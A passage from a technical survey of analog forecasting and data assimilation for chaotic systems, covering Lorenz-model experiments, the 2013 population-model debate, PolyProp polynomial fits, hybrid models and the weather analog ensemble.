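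A particle filter leaves the ensemble members where they are. It weights each member by how probable the observation would be if that member were the true state, then draws a new ensemble according to the weights. It can therefore represent distributions of any shape, such as an ensemble split between the two wings of the Lorenz attractor, but a few members can end up with nearly all the weight. Katzfuss, Stroud and Wikle explain in *Understanding the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2016) that the ensemble Kalman filter avoids this collapse by shifting members instead of reweighting them.

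A smoother adds a backward pass that also uses later observations. This improves estimates of past states but not of the present state, because no later observations exist yet.

### Replacing the model with analogs

The analog version changes only the forecast stage. Between one observation and the next, it repeats these steps for every member of the ensemble:

1. Find the member's K nearest analogs in the catalog.
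2. Combine the analogs and their successors into a forecast mean and covariance, using the locally constant, incremental or linear method.
3. Draw one state at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. This state is the member's new position.

The third step can instead draw one of the K possible outcomes, with probabilities equal to the kernel weights. The usual update follows when an observation arrives.

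The random draw replaces η. Platzer and colleagues note that errors in analog forecasts play the same role in data assimilation as model errors. Unlike in a plain analog ensemble, the members' starting positions already represent uncertainty about the present state. But each draw adds the analogs' own scatter, so a sparse catalog still makes the ensemble too wide.

In the Lorenz-63 experiment of Lguensat and colleagues, the method needs 800 searches per observation because each of the 100 members takes eight steps between observations.

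### Lorenz-63 with a clean catalog

The main experiments used these settings:

| | Tandeo and colleagues, Lorenz-63 | Lguensat and colleagues, Lorenz-63 | Lguensat and colleagues, Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed variables | All 3 | x only | 20 of 40 |
| Noise variance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Time between observations | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Catalog states | 1,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 million | 20,000 |
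| Analogs, K | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Ensemble members | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Tandeo and colleagues ran the same smoother with analogs and with the true Lorenz equations. The analog version's error fell as the catalog grew. With a million states, its root-mean-square error was within 0.05 of that obtained with the true equations whenever observations were at least 0.08 time units apart. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 1.41, so not knowing the equations added little error by comparison.

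The gap was larger when observations came every 0.01 time units. With the true equations, the smoother can combine many measurements of almost the same state and become very accurate. The analog version adds scatter at every step, which probably limits how much it can gain from older measurements. A linear model with one set of slopes for the whole attractor was good enough at this interval but failed at intervals of 0.08 and above, where the analogs still worked.

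These figures are for a smoother, so they measure how well analogs reconstruct the past. A forecaster needs the filter's estimate, which is less accurate. Lguensat and colleagues tested a smoother and two filters with x as the only observed variable, using the locally constant forecast. The smoother had the lowest error, followed by the particle filter and then the ensemble Kalman filter. All three became more accurate as the catalog grew.

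Lguensat and colleagues plot the benchmarks that use the true equations but don't give numbers for them. In *Analog data assimilation for the selection of suitable general circulation models*, Ruiz, Ailliot and colleagues (2022) summarize the result as the analog and true-model Kalman filters performing almost equally well when the catalog is large enough. Their summary is not independent, because Ailliot and Tandeo worked on all three papers.

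### Noise and wrong dynamics in the catalog

A clean catalog of complete states is a generous assumption. Lguensat and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the transitions between successive catalog states and repeated the Lorenz-63 test with linear forecasts and 100,000 catalog states. The errors, averaged over all three variables, were:

| Variance of the catalog noise | Ensemble Kalman filter | Particle filter | Kalman smoother |
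|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 2.31 | 2.14 |

Quadrupling the noise variance raised the errors by about 40 percent for the two filters and 74 percent for the smoother. This is a severe test because at a state such as (4, 7, 14) the system moves only about 0.6 in one step of 0.01, while noise with variance 2 has a standard deviation of 1.41 in each variable. A single recorded transition therefore gives almost no information about the direction of motion, and the regression recovers it only by pooling 50 transitions.

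The catalog noise also makes earlier observations less useful. It enters the regression residuals, so the random draws add it to the ensemble at every step. With a noise variance of 2, eight steps add a variance of about 16 if we ignore how the dynamics stretch or shrink it. The gain for x would then be at least 16/(16 + 2), or 0.89, and the filter would mostly copy the latest measurement.

Lguensat and colleagues also tested a catalog that came partly from the wrong system. They combined three Lorenz-63 catalogs of equal length, with σ set to 7, 10 and 13, and assimilated observations from the system with σ = 10. They used a particle filter whose members were catalog states, so that they could trace each member to its source catalog. The correct catalog supplied the largest share of the members about 60 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for σ = 7 and 24 percent for σ = 13.

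The error was 1.21 with the correct catalog alone, 1.29 with all three catalogs, and 1.42 with only the two wrong ones. Observations therefore limit the error from the wrong-dynamics term D. But the test is somewhat lenient, because the wrong values lie equally far on either side of the right one and their errors may partly cancel.

Ruiz and colleagues developed this idea into a way to choose among competing models. They run one analog filter for each model, with a catalog of that model's output, and score every forecast by the probability it gave to the next observation. For a single observed variable with forecast mean m and forecast variance P, the score is

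−½(y − m)²/(P + R) − ½ ln(P + R) − ½ ln(2π)

The first term penalizes forecast error, and the second penalizes too much forecast uncertainty. On a Lorenz-63 system with an added constant force and on SPEEDY, a simplified model of the global atmosphere, the analog version was as good at selecting models as a version that ran them. It also detected differences in local dynamics between models with similar long-run means and variances. Existing archives of model output can serve as the catalogs for this purpose, which avoids rerunning the models.

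### Forty variables

Lguensat and colleagues used the 40-variable Lorenz-96 ring with F = 8 and observed 20 randomly chosen variables. Searching for analogs over all 40 variables did clearly worse than searching locally. The researchers estimate that finding 50 analogs of a given quality would take about 10³⁵ states with the full search and 2 million with the local one.

The first figure is based on a 40-dimensional ring. If the attractor's dimension grows in proportion to the number of variables, from 6.5 for 10 variables to about 26 for 40, the number of states required falls to roughly 4 × 10²³, which is still unattainable.

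With local searches and Gaussian draws, the errors were:

| Method | Constant | Incremental | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Kalman smoother | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Particle filter | 3.17 | 4.22 | 4.46 |

Each variable has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the Kalman filter with linear forecasts removed most of the uncertainty even though half the variables were unobserved. The particle filter, which had beaten the Kalman filter on Lorenz-63, was worse than climatology with two of the three forecasts.

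The cause is that the weights collapse. If one member's squared misfits average the noise variance and another's average twice that, the 
worse member gets 61 percent of the better one's weight with one observation, but only 1/22,000 of it with 20. Changing the number of members or analogs, or adding small random perturbations, did not fix the problem.

Lguensat and colleagues list no errors for the true equations on this ring, so their results show which analog methods work best there but not how much accuracy they lose by replacing the equations. The errors were nearly equal on Lorenz-63, but that may not hold on the ring, where close analogs are much rarer.

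### The Kalman–Takens filter

Lguensat and colleagues used a catalog of all three Lorenz variables, even when they observed only x. Such a catalog can come from a model simulation, but not from a long record of x alone. *Kalman-Takens filtering in the presence of dynamical noise* (Hamilton, Berry and Sauer, 2016) describes a filter that needs only a noisy record of the observed variable.

The Kalman filter's state is a delay list. The filter spreads an ensemble of these lists around its current estimate and advances each by one reading, using a locally constant forecast from the 20 nearest lists in the training record.

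The next measurement then corrects the whole list through the Kalman gain. Because errors in neighboring entries are correlated, it also improves the older entries, so the next analog search uses values with some of the noise removed instead of raw measurements.

Hamilton and colleagues tested the filter on Lorenz-63 with random forcing, using 8,000 training points, lists of three readings, and measurement noise with a variance of 20. The raw measurements of x had an error of 4.49. With weak random forcing, the filter reduced this to 2.95, compared with 2.34 for a filter that used the true equations. When the variance of the forcing was about six times as large, the error was 3.29 for the filter and 3.21 for the one that used the true equations.

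The gap shrank from 26 percent to under 3 percent. Strong random forcing makes the future uncertain even when the equations are known, so knowing them helps less. Averages over five runs at three levels of measurement noise showed the same pattern. Hamilton and colleagues call the true-equation filter's advantage slight and confined to very low forcing, which understates a 26 percent difference.

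In practice, the model that analogs would replace usually has errors. In earlier tests without random forcing, the Kalman–Takens filter was sometimes more accurate than a filter whose model had large errors. Because the analogs come from the system itself, their errors arise from sparse or noisy data and can shrink with a better record. An error in a model's equations biases every ensemble member in the same direction at every step. A model with small errors can still be more accurate than analogs when the record is short.

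Both kinds of filter need the covariances of the measurement noise and the random forcing, but noise and forcing are hard to tell apart in a record. The filter should remove measurement noise but keep the effects of random forcing, which are real changes in the system. Hamilton and colleagues separate the two using the fact that random forcing affects all later states, whereas a measurement error affects only one reading. At each step, the filter computes the difference between the measurement and its forecast. It uses the square of this difference to help estimate the measurement noise and the product of successive differences to help estimate the forcing, then averages these rough estimates over time.

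The estimates of measurement noise stayed reasonably close to the true value of 20 at every level of forcing. The estimates of the forcing rose with its true strength but were on a different scale, because delay coordinates stretch and compress the space of states. These forcing estimates can show that one record has more random forcing than another, but they do not give the variance of the forcing in the original equations.

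The filter can also reduce noise in the catalog before forecasting begins. *Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* (2017) filters the training record, then makes ordinary nearest-neighbor forecasts from the result. Updating only the present state would leave the noise in past states.

The filter works only with delay lists of x, so it does not estimate y or z. *Model free data assimilation with Takens embedding* (2024) adds a map from delay lists to the full state. Learning this map requires a record that includes the missing variables, so the method suits cases where a temporary campaign measured every variable and routine instruments now measure only one.

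### Analogs that supply only the covariances

When a good model exists but takes a lot of computation to run, analogs can handle a smaller part of the computation. The ensemble Kalman filter runs the model once per member, mainly to estimate how forecast errors in different variables are related. Ensemble optimal interpolation needs less computation because it makes a single forecast and takes the error covariance P from a fixed set of past model states. But those states represent the whole attractor, and the relations between errors vary across it.

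In *Analog ensemble data assimilation and a method for constructing analogs*, Grooms (2020) proposed taking P from analogs of the forecast instead. After each model run, the method finds the 100 catalog states nearest to the forecast and computes their covariance, without using their successors. How widely these states scatter depends on the density of the catalog, so the method keeps their correlations but rescales their variances. *Machine Learning Techniques to Construct Patched Analog Ensembles for Data Assimilation* (2021), which builds on this work, sets the square root of the average variance to a value that the forecaster tunes.

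Grooms tested the idea on a Lorenz-96 variant with 2,624 variables, which combines 41 large-scale variables with small-scale motions. The observations covered every fourth variable at intervals of 0.2 time units, with a noise variance of 0.5. With each method at its best settings, the errors were:

| Source of the covariances | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of past states | 2.27 |
| 100 nearest of 1,000 states | 2.01 |
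| 100 nearest of 41,000 states | 1.90 |
| 100 states generated by a neural network | 1.30 |
| 100 model runs (ensemble Kalman filter) | 1.35 |

A state picked at random would have an error of 4.97. The small catalog closed 28 percent of the gap between the fixed set and the full ensemble, although its analogs were just the nearest tenth of the catalog and would have been useless as forecasts. Analogs used here only need to come from roughly the right part of the attractor.

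Enlarging the catalog 41 times closed another 12 percent of the gap. The distance formula predicts a gain this small in high dimension. If d were 25, a catalog 41 times larger would bring the analogs only about 14 percent closer.

The neural network was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a state into a short list of numbers and rebuild the state from it. Grooms trained it on 70,000 model states, compressed each forecast into 492 numbers, added random noise to them, and decoded the results into 100 new states. Grooms calls these states constructed analogs, but unlike van den Dool's, they are not weighted sums of past states. The constructed analogs matched the full ensemble with one model run per observation instead of 100.

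The difference between 1.30 and 1.35 is too small to show that generated states are better than model runs. Training such a network on a full weather model would be much harder, and Grooms suggests generating small regions separately, as with local analogs.

### Learned neural models in the same role

Neural networks are now an alternative to analogs for both of the jobs analogs do in a filter. *Accounting for model error in ensemble variational data assimilation* (2026) uses networks trained to produce random forecasts to supply the ensemble for Lorenz-63 and a larger system, as analog draws do in the methods above. Bocquet, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the performance of data assimilation neural networks for chaotic dynamics*, study networks that learn the update itself. These networks can match ensemble methods with a single forecast, which was also the aim of Grooms's method.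 They seem to recognize local patterns rather than memorize whole states, so they scale to larger systems for much the same reason that local analogs do.

*Neural Conditional Gaussian Model* (2026) reports a test of filters on a 40-variable Lorenz-96 ring with random forcing. The filters received noisy readings of only four variables every 0.05 time units. Two learned models and an ensemble Kalman filter behaved broadly alike and followed the main changes in the true state. The test also included three other classical filters but no analog filter.

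Analog and neural filters have therefore each performed nearly as well as filters that use the known equations, but they were tested on different systems, observations and amounts of data, so the results do not show which is better. A direct test would train both filters on the same record and vary its length and noise, because the analog filter's error depends strongly on each.

Most learned filters need retraining for a new system, according to *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026), which instead presents a network trained in advance on many systems. An analog filter needs no training, but it needs a catalog from the new system, which may take far longer to collect than a network takes to train.

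## Analogs against fitted equations: the population-model experiment of 2013

Forecasters who know the form of a system's equations usually still have to estimate the parameters from data. Ecologists often have only a few dozen noisy population counts for this. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) asked whether the correct equations, fitted to such records by a standard method, would forecast better than methods that use no equations. An analog-type method gave the most accurate short-term forecasts.

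### Four simulated populations and a cannibalistic beetle

The experiment used simulated data from four population models and seven laboratory series of flour beetles. The simplest model was the logistic map:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) · (1 − x(t)/K)

Here x is the population, r its growth rate, and K sets the scale. The settings appear in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, a critique by Hartig and Dormann (2013). With r = 3.7 and K = 1 the map is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.35 per step. Random forcing altered the population by about 0.5 percent at each step, and the counts had errors of about 20 percent. In their rerun of the experiment, they used series of 100 steps, 50 for fitting and 50 for testing.

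Perretti and colleagues fitted the equations by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data. They had to estimate the true population at every time step as well as r, K and the size of the measurement error. They compared the fitted equations with state-space reconstruction, the family of delay-coordinate methods that includes simplex projection and the S-map. The reconstruction used a single time series even where the model had several variables.

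The score was the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the test data, so climatology scores about 1. Forecasts from the equations started from the true population rather than a noisy count, so errors in the starting state cannot explain their poor results.

The beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, eats its own young, which makes its numbers fluctuate strongly. *Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* gives the usual equations for the numbers of larvae (L), pupae (P) and adults (A), with one step every two weeks:

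L(t+1) = b · A(t) · exp(−c_el L(t) − c_ea A(t))

P(t+1) = (1 − μ_l) · L(t)

A(t+1) = P(t) · exp(−c_pa A(t)) + (1 − μ_a) · A(t)

The exponentials describe cannibalism, and the two μ terms are death rates. In a well-known experiment with this beetle, researchers set c_pa to seven values, with three replicates of each, and counted every stage for 82 weeks. Each series therefore has only about 40 readings. The equations only approximate real beetles, whereas they were exactly right in the simulations, so the laboratory data provide a slightly different test.

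### How the right equations gave bad forecasts

The fitting procedure often produced parameters far from the true ones. When Hartig and Dormann repeated it on 50 simulated logistic series, the estimates of r were too low, in the range where the population is stable. A population with r = 2.9, for example, settles at 1 − 1/2.9, or 0.66, which is close to the average of the chaotic series. The fit overestimated measurement error because it had to account for fluctuations that a stable population doesn't produce.

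When a system is chaotic, a fitting method that compares long model runs with the data can select parameters that give a steady population instead of the true parameters. A model that always predicts the average has a typical error of one standard deviation, the same as climatology. A run of the true model soon diverges from the actual population and, like a single analog, ends up with an error about 1.4 times as large. Hartig and Dormann varied r from 3.2 to 3.9 and found that the bias toward a steady population appeared as soon as the map became chaotic, at about 3.57.

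This argument is exact only for runs that are not corrected along the way. The fitted model also includes random forcing, which lets the inferred population shift slightly at every step, so the model with the true parameters can in principle follow the whole series. But these shifts are only about half a percent, while chaos amplifies an error by a factor of about 30 million over 50 readings. Very few sequences of populations stay close to all the data, and the search can easily miss them. Hartig and Dormann had to run the original procedure for 5 million iterations to get acceptable convergence, and they suspected the search algorithm. Part of the bias may therefore come from the search rather than from the probabilities it was meant to explore.

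Either way, the error did not come from the equations themselves. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) cites a proof that no probabilistic forecast has a better expected score than the process that generated the data, provided the score is proper, meaning that it rewards honest probabilities. A single run of the true model can have a larger root-mean-square error than climatology at long lead times, but the mean of many runs would not.

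### Hartig and Dormann's remedy

Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 readings into ten pieces of five and fitted them with shared parameters but a separate, unknown starting population for each piece. Within a piece, an initial error grows only about fourfold, so the true parameters still match the data better than a steady population does. The method discards the information that links one piece to the next and no longer maximizes the true likelihood, but its estimates of r were nearly unbiased and it converged in far fewer iterations.

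Forecasts with the new estimates were only slightly worse than forecasts with the true parameters. Hartig and Dormann also concluded that the new forecasts were better than the model-free methods at short leads, but they did not run those methods. They compared their own forecast errors with the values that Perretti and colleagues had published. Their code contained the true strength of the random forcing, which an ecologist would not know. The ranking against analogs is less secure than the removal of the bias, which is well supported.

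### The reply, and what remains open

In their reply, Perretti and colleagues argued that the equations an ecologist writes down never match the real system, and they called the assumption that they do "the true model myth". Munch made the related point in *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction* (2018) that much of what ecologists treat as random forcing may be the effect of unmeasured variables. Delay coordinates can recover part of that effect, whereas it becomes noise in a fitted model that lacks those variables.

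The reply is reasonable as practical advice, but it supports a different claim. In the 2013 simulations, the fitted equations had every structural advantage, and the striking result was that they still did worse than the analogs. Hartig and Dormann showed that a better fit removes most of that disadvantage for the logistic map. They conjectured, but did not show, that better fitting would do the same for the other three models, and they did not analyze the beetle data.

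A later response, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, separates the problem of unstable estimation from that of wrong equations. It argues for keeping parametric models because standard Bayesian checks can reveal that a fitted model has failed, while the reliability of a nonparametric forecast is unknown. The claim about nonparametric forecasts is too strong, because testing an analog forecast on held-out data measures its error directly, although only for conditions like those in the record.

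Ecologists have not agreed on how to interpret the result. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites both sides without resolving the disagreement. It also reports that for some wild animal populations the most accurate forecast was the latest count, which favors neither fitted equations nor analogs. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization*, from 2023, still states that a well-tuned model-free method may outperform the correct mechanistic model. This is true of fitted models, but readers would be wrong to conclude that knowing the equations doesn't help.

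### A break-even catalog size

The exchange suggests a more useful question: how wrong must the equations be before analogs do better? Suppose that both forecasts start from an exactly known present state, and that the wrong equations add error at a rate c. Chaos amplifies what has already accumulated, so the model's error E follows

dE/dt ≈ λE + c

and, starting from zero,

E(T) = (c/λ)(e^(λT) − 1)

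After a Lyapunov time or two, this error is nearly the same as that of a perfect model started a distance c/λ from the present state. Dividing c/λ by the attractor's size gives δ, the relative error of the equations, which is roughly the error they would add in one Lyapunov time without amplification.

A copied successor starts with an error of about N^(−1/d) on the same scale. Its error then grows by the same factor, e^(λT), which cancels from the comparison. The analog forecast is more accurate if N^(−1/d) is less than δ, or

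N > δ^(−d)

For equations with a relative error of 1 percent, the break-even catalogs are:

| Attractor dimension d | Copied successor, δ^(−d) | Local linear forecast, δ^(−d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 13,000 states | 115 states |
| 10 | 10²⁰ states | 10¹⁰ states |

At one state a day, recording 13,000 states takes 36 years, and recording 10²⁰ takes about 20 million times the age of the universe. The last column uses Farmer and Sidorowich's result that the error of a local linear fit falls as N^(−2/d). That result assumes many more analogs than slopes to fit, so 115 states is an optimistic estimate.

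The calculation also assumes clean, independent catalog states from an unchanged system, and it sets all constant factors to 1. It does not apply at very short leads, where the model has not yet accumulated error but the analog already has its initial mismatch. An uncertain present state adds the same error to both forecasts, and if that error is larger than δ, the choice between them hardly matters.

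The relative error δ can be much larger than the error in a parameter. In Atencia and Zawadzki's altered Lorenz-63 model, ρ was about 2 percent too low, which changed the rate of motion at the state (4, 7, 14) by about 2 units per time unit. Dividing by λ gives an equivalent starting error of 2.2. With the scale factor of 28.2 that Platzer and colleagues found at one Lorenz-63 state, δ is about 0.08, and the break-even catalog has only about 200 states. The true break-even size is probably larger, because the error partly cancels when it changes sign as the trajectory crosses to the other wing.

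The same reasoning makes the 2013 result less surprising. A growth rate of 2.9 instead of 3.7 is an error of 22 percent. The logistic map's attractor has a dimension of at most 1, so about five noise-free counts would be enough for analogs to compete with equations with an error that large. Counts with 20 percent errors are much less useful than noise-free ones, but the record had 50 of them.

### Machine precision from a global fit

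Analogs are not the only way to forecast without equations, and with clean data they are far from the best. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, fitted one polynomial to the whole attractor instead of a separate fit around each state. Their method, PolyProp, has three steps:

1. For every recorded state, compute all products of its variables up to a chosen degree p, such as x, y², and xyz.
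2. Use ordinary least squares to regress the next recorded state on these products.
3. Apply the fitted polynomial to the present state, then to its own output, and so on.

The polynomial approximates the flow map over one short step. The Lorenz-63 flow map is not a polynomial, even though the right-hand sides of the equations are, so the method does not start with the correct form. The method also worked on a system whose equations contain sines, and on Lorenz-96 rings with five to nine variables.

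Schötz and Boers measured how long a forecast stays within half a standard deviation of the reference trajectory. On Lorenz-63 they report:

| Forecast | Training states | Horizon, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods | 50,000 to 100,000 | 13 |
| True equations, 64-bit arithmetic | none | 32 |
| True equations, 512-bit arithmetic | none | 35 |
| PolyProp, 64-bit data | 16,000 | 36 |
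| PolyProp, 512-bit data | 33,000 | 105 |

PolyProp's calculations used 512 bits per number, which is more than 150 significant digits. With ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, its horizon was 21. High-degree products of the variables are nearly redundant on an attractor this thin, so the regression matrices are nearly singular, as they are in a local fit to a flat set of analogs. The extra digits prevent rounding errors from ruining the solution. Regularization, the usual remedy, made the forecasts worse because it biases the coefficients.

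In a rough calculation with 16,000 states, the nearest analog is typically about 0.26 away, or 1.8 percent of the standard deviation that Schötz and Boers use. The error of a forecast that copies the analog's successors should reach half a standard deviation after only ln(0.5/0.018) ≈ 3.3 Lyapunov times. Extending the forecast to 36 Lyapunov times at the same accuracy would take about 10³³ states.

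### Why a global fit gets more from the same data

A local forecast uses only the analogs near the present state, whereas a global fit uses every recorded state to determine each coefficient. The global fit works because the flow map is smooth, so its behavior in one part of the attractor constrains its behavior elsewhere.

The gain also comes from raising the degree. A polynomial of degree p in n variables has

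(n + p)! / (n! p!)

coefficients. For three variables this is 165 at degree 8 and 969 at degree 16. For a sufficiently smooth flow map, each additional degree divides the error by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were 10, going from degree 8 to degree 16 would reduce the error 100 million times while needing only about six times as many coefficients. A local linear forecast would need a catalog about 170 million times larger for the same improvement on Lorenz-63. In general, the degree that N states can support grows as N^(1/n), so the error of a global fit falls exponentially in N^(1/n), faster than any fixed power of N.

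Here n is the number of variables, not the attractor's dimension. The difference matters for systems such as the 21-variable Lorenz-96 ring at F = 5, whose attractor has a dimension of only 3.1. For that system, the break-even formula with its constant factor set to 1 gives about 1.6 million states for a 1 percent analog, and the pair counts of Cecconi and colleagues suggest that far fewer are enough. A full polynomial of degree 8 has 4.3 million coefficients and needs at least that many states to determine them. Restricting each variable's equation to its neighbors on the ring would greatly reduce that number, just as matching only neighboring variables reduces the number of states needed for local analogs. Analogs keep their advantage when the state has many variables, the attractor has few dimensions, and the forecaster has no such local structure to exploit.

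### What noise takes away

Schötz and Boers consider the forecasting problem essentially solved for low-dimensional chaotic systems when the data contain no noise. Their results justify this for fully observed, deterministic systems with a few variables, although no instrument can measure to 150 digits. Their reference trajectory is also a numerical solution, with a step of about 0.001, so the longest horizons measure agreement with that computation and not with the exact solution of the equations.

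The PolyProp tests represent measurement noise as a loss of precision. Trained on less precise data, PolyProp forecast as well as a solver that had the true equations and started from the same imprecise state. The forecast horizon is then about ln(0.5/ε) Lyapunov times, where ε is the error in the starting state as a fraction of the standard deviation. For 64-bit numbers, ε is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the formula gives 35, close to the measured 36. For an error of 1 percent, it gives 3.9. An analog forecast that copies the successor of the closest of the same 16,000 states should last about 3.1 Lyapunov times if the catalog is noisy too. An error of 1 percent would therefore reduce PolyProp's lead over the analog forecast from more than 30 Lyapunov times to less than one.

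The estimate of 3.9 depends on the fitted polynomial remaining accurate. Noise in the recorded states biases its coefficients just as it biases the slopes of a local regression, and high powers of a noisy reading are noisier than the reading itself. A forecaster would have to fit a lower-degree polynomial or use more data.

Schötz and Boers call their forecast optimal only among methods that don't use data assimilation to improve the estimate of the starting state. With noisy data, a filter that improves that estimate may therefore extend the forecast more than a better approximation to the dynamics would.

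The logistic equations are also a global fit. They have only two parameters to estimate, r and K, so they should use 50 readings far more efficiently than analogs can. The 2013 experiment shows how that efficiency can disappear when noise is large and the equations are fitted using the wrong kind of match.

### Combining wrong equations with data

A forecaster with imperfect equations and a modest record can use both. *Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* keeps some of the equations and replaces others with nearest-neighbor forecasts. In the beetle model, replacing the equation for larvae would remove three of the six parameters, leaving three to estimate from the same short series. In tests on Lorenz-63 and other systems, the hybrid method gave better short-term forecasts when the parameters were very uncertain. *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of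 mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, by Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, extended the comparison on the beetle data to include estimates of forecast uncertainty.

Another kind of hybrid keeps all the equations and learns to correct their output. The break-even argument suggests why this can be better than either method alone. The correction has a size of about δ and varies smoothly over the attractor. Copying it from the nearest analog therefore leaves an error of about

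δ · N^(−1/d)

which is the product of the two separate errors. With δ = 0.01 and 13,000 clean Lorenz-63 states, the equations and the analogs each have an error of 0.01, while the hybrid has 0.0001. That would extend the forecast by ln(100), or 4.6 Lyapunov times. In ten dimensions with 10,000 states, the hybrid reduces the equations' error only from 0.01 to 0.004, which adds 0.9 Lyapunov times, but even these poor analogs are of some use.

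Noise limits this hybrid too. If the measurements have errors of 1 percent, a correction of 1 percent taken from a single analog is mostly noise and would make the forecast worse. Averaging the corrections from 50 analogs would reduce the noise to about 0.2 percent.

In *Forecasting chaotic dynamic using hybrid system*, Baia, Matteuzzi and Bagnoli (2025) used a neural network for the correction. At each short time step, equations with slightly wrong parameters produce a provisional next state. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, receives the current and provisional states and adds a correction. The next step starts from the corrected state.

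They trained the network on windows of measurements. In the first part of each window, each available measurement reset the state. In the second, the hybrid ran freely, and training reduced the difference between its output and the measurements. This penalizes errors that build up over many steps, which one-step training can miss. Because the measurements were farther apart than the integration steps, the equations also filled in the states between measurements.

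The equations were integrated with Euler's method, a crude scheme that assumes the rate of change stays constant during each step. The network therefore had to correct numerical errors as well as wrong parameters. Correcting both together is convenient in practice, but it makes it harder to judge how much correcting the parameters alone would help.

If only some variables are available when the forecast begins, Baia and colleagues start an ensemble with random values for the missing ones. At each measurement they replace the worst-fitting half with slightly perturbed copies of the better half, much as a particle filter does. They report long forecasts from partial measurements on two low-dimensional systems inspired by atmospheric dynamics. However, the network's training data contained every variable, so a forecaster with a long record of x alone could not train it this way.

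## Analogs drawn from model archives: surface winds and El Niño

Weather and climate centers have imperfect models and long archives of their output. Van den Dool estimated that finding a close match for a whole hemisphere would require about 10³⁰ years of maps, so practical methods match only a small region or a few variables. Most of them also take their catalog from a model, which can supply thousands of years of states, compared with the decades available from instruments.

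### Twelve-hour forecasts from a small circle

In 1989 van den Dool searched for analogs only within a circle around the place he wanted to forecast. The circle had a radius of about 900 kilometers and covered about 1 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. That radius suits a 12-hour forecast because a weather system moving at 20 meters per second covers about 860 kilometers in that time. Most weather outside the circle would not reach the center before the forecast ends.

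He made 3,000 winter forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface over West Virginia from a 15-year catalog. To beat persistence, an analog had to match the current map to within about 40 meters, and almost every case had an analog that close. The average initial mismatch was 33 meters. After 12 hours, the mean of the five best analogs had a root-mean-square error of 52 meters, and its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.77 with the observed changes.

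Van den Dool also drew a forecast map of eastern North America by finding separate analogs for each of 25 points, and the result still looked like a weather map. For a 24-hour forecast, he searched for analogs of the 12-hour forecast maps, and the margin over persistence grew. The spread among the analogs was a very good predictor of the forecast's skill, so users could use it to judge when to distrust a forecast.

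### The analog ensemble

Numerical models already made better short-range forecasts than this. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, therefore let a model predict the weather and used analogs to turn its single forecast into probabilities. Their catalog pairs past forecasts from one model with the observations that later tested them. For each station and lead time, the method works as follows:

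1. Take the model's current forecast for the station.
2. Compare it with every archived forecast for the same station and lead time.
3. Keep the K most similar.
4. Use the observations from the times those K forecasts were for as the ensemble.

The analog here is a past forecast, and the observation paired with it takes the place of the successor. The distance between the current forecast F, for time t, and an archived forecast A, for time t′, is

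Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · √( Σⱼ (F_(i,t+j) − A_(i,t′+j))² )

The outer sum runs over the variables, such as wind speed, wind direction and pressure. Dividing by σᵢ, the standard deviation of past forecasts of variable i, puts the variables on a common scale, and the weight wᵢ sets how much each counts. The inner sum runs over a short time window, from j = −m to m, so the forecasts must agree in trend as well as value.

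Suppose the model predicts winds of 6, 8 and 10 meters per second at three successive times. Before scaling, an archived forecast of 7, 8 and 9 is at a distance of 1.4 from this prediction, while one of 10, 8 and 6 is at a distance of 5.7, although both match the prediction at the middle time.

The method corrects the model's bias without estimating it. If the model predicts 8 meters per second at a sheltered station, and the observed wind after similar forecasts was between 4 and 7, the ensemble values also fall between 4 and 7. The correction can also depend on the weather. If the model is too windy only in westerly flow, matching on wind direction selects past westerly cases with the same error. Because the ensemble members are real observations, the wrong-dynamics term D affects only which cases the search selects. The method works only while the model's errors stay the same, so a model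 upgrade can make an old archive misleading.

Delle Monache and colleagues used an archive of only 12 to 15 months. At one forecast a day, 15 months gives about 450 candidates. If the forecasts vary in about three independent ways, the 20th nearest analog is at a distance of 0.35 by the formula for analog distances, on a scale where 1 takes in the whole catalog. Such a loose match would be a poor start for forecasting the weather from analogs, but here the model has already calculated how the weather will develop. The analogs only have to supply the relation between forecast and observation, which usually varies more smoothly.

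A test of the analog ensemble covered 550 stations across the contiguous United States, with forecasts of wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead. The analog forecasts were built from a single run of a Canadian global model. The main comparison was with a 21-member Canadian regional ensemble that had its own statistical correction. The analog ensemble was reliable, had equal or better skill, and needed less computing in real time. It also did at least as well as a logistic regression fitted to the same single run. The test ran for 100 days, from late April to the end of July 2011, so it included no winter storms.

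Forecasters have since applied the method to wind and solar power and to energy demand. In *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to forecast the speed and magnetic field of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the sun. Their forecasts could be more accurate than persistence, climatology and the assumption that conditions repeat after one solar rotation. Averaging the analogs loses the fluctuations, so they reduced the ensemble according to the strength of its members' variations at each frequency.

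### Strong winds and heavy rain

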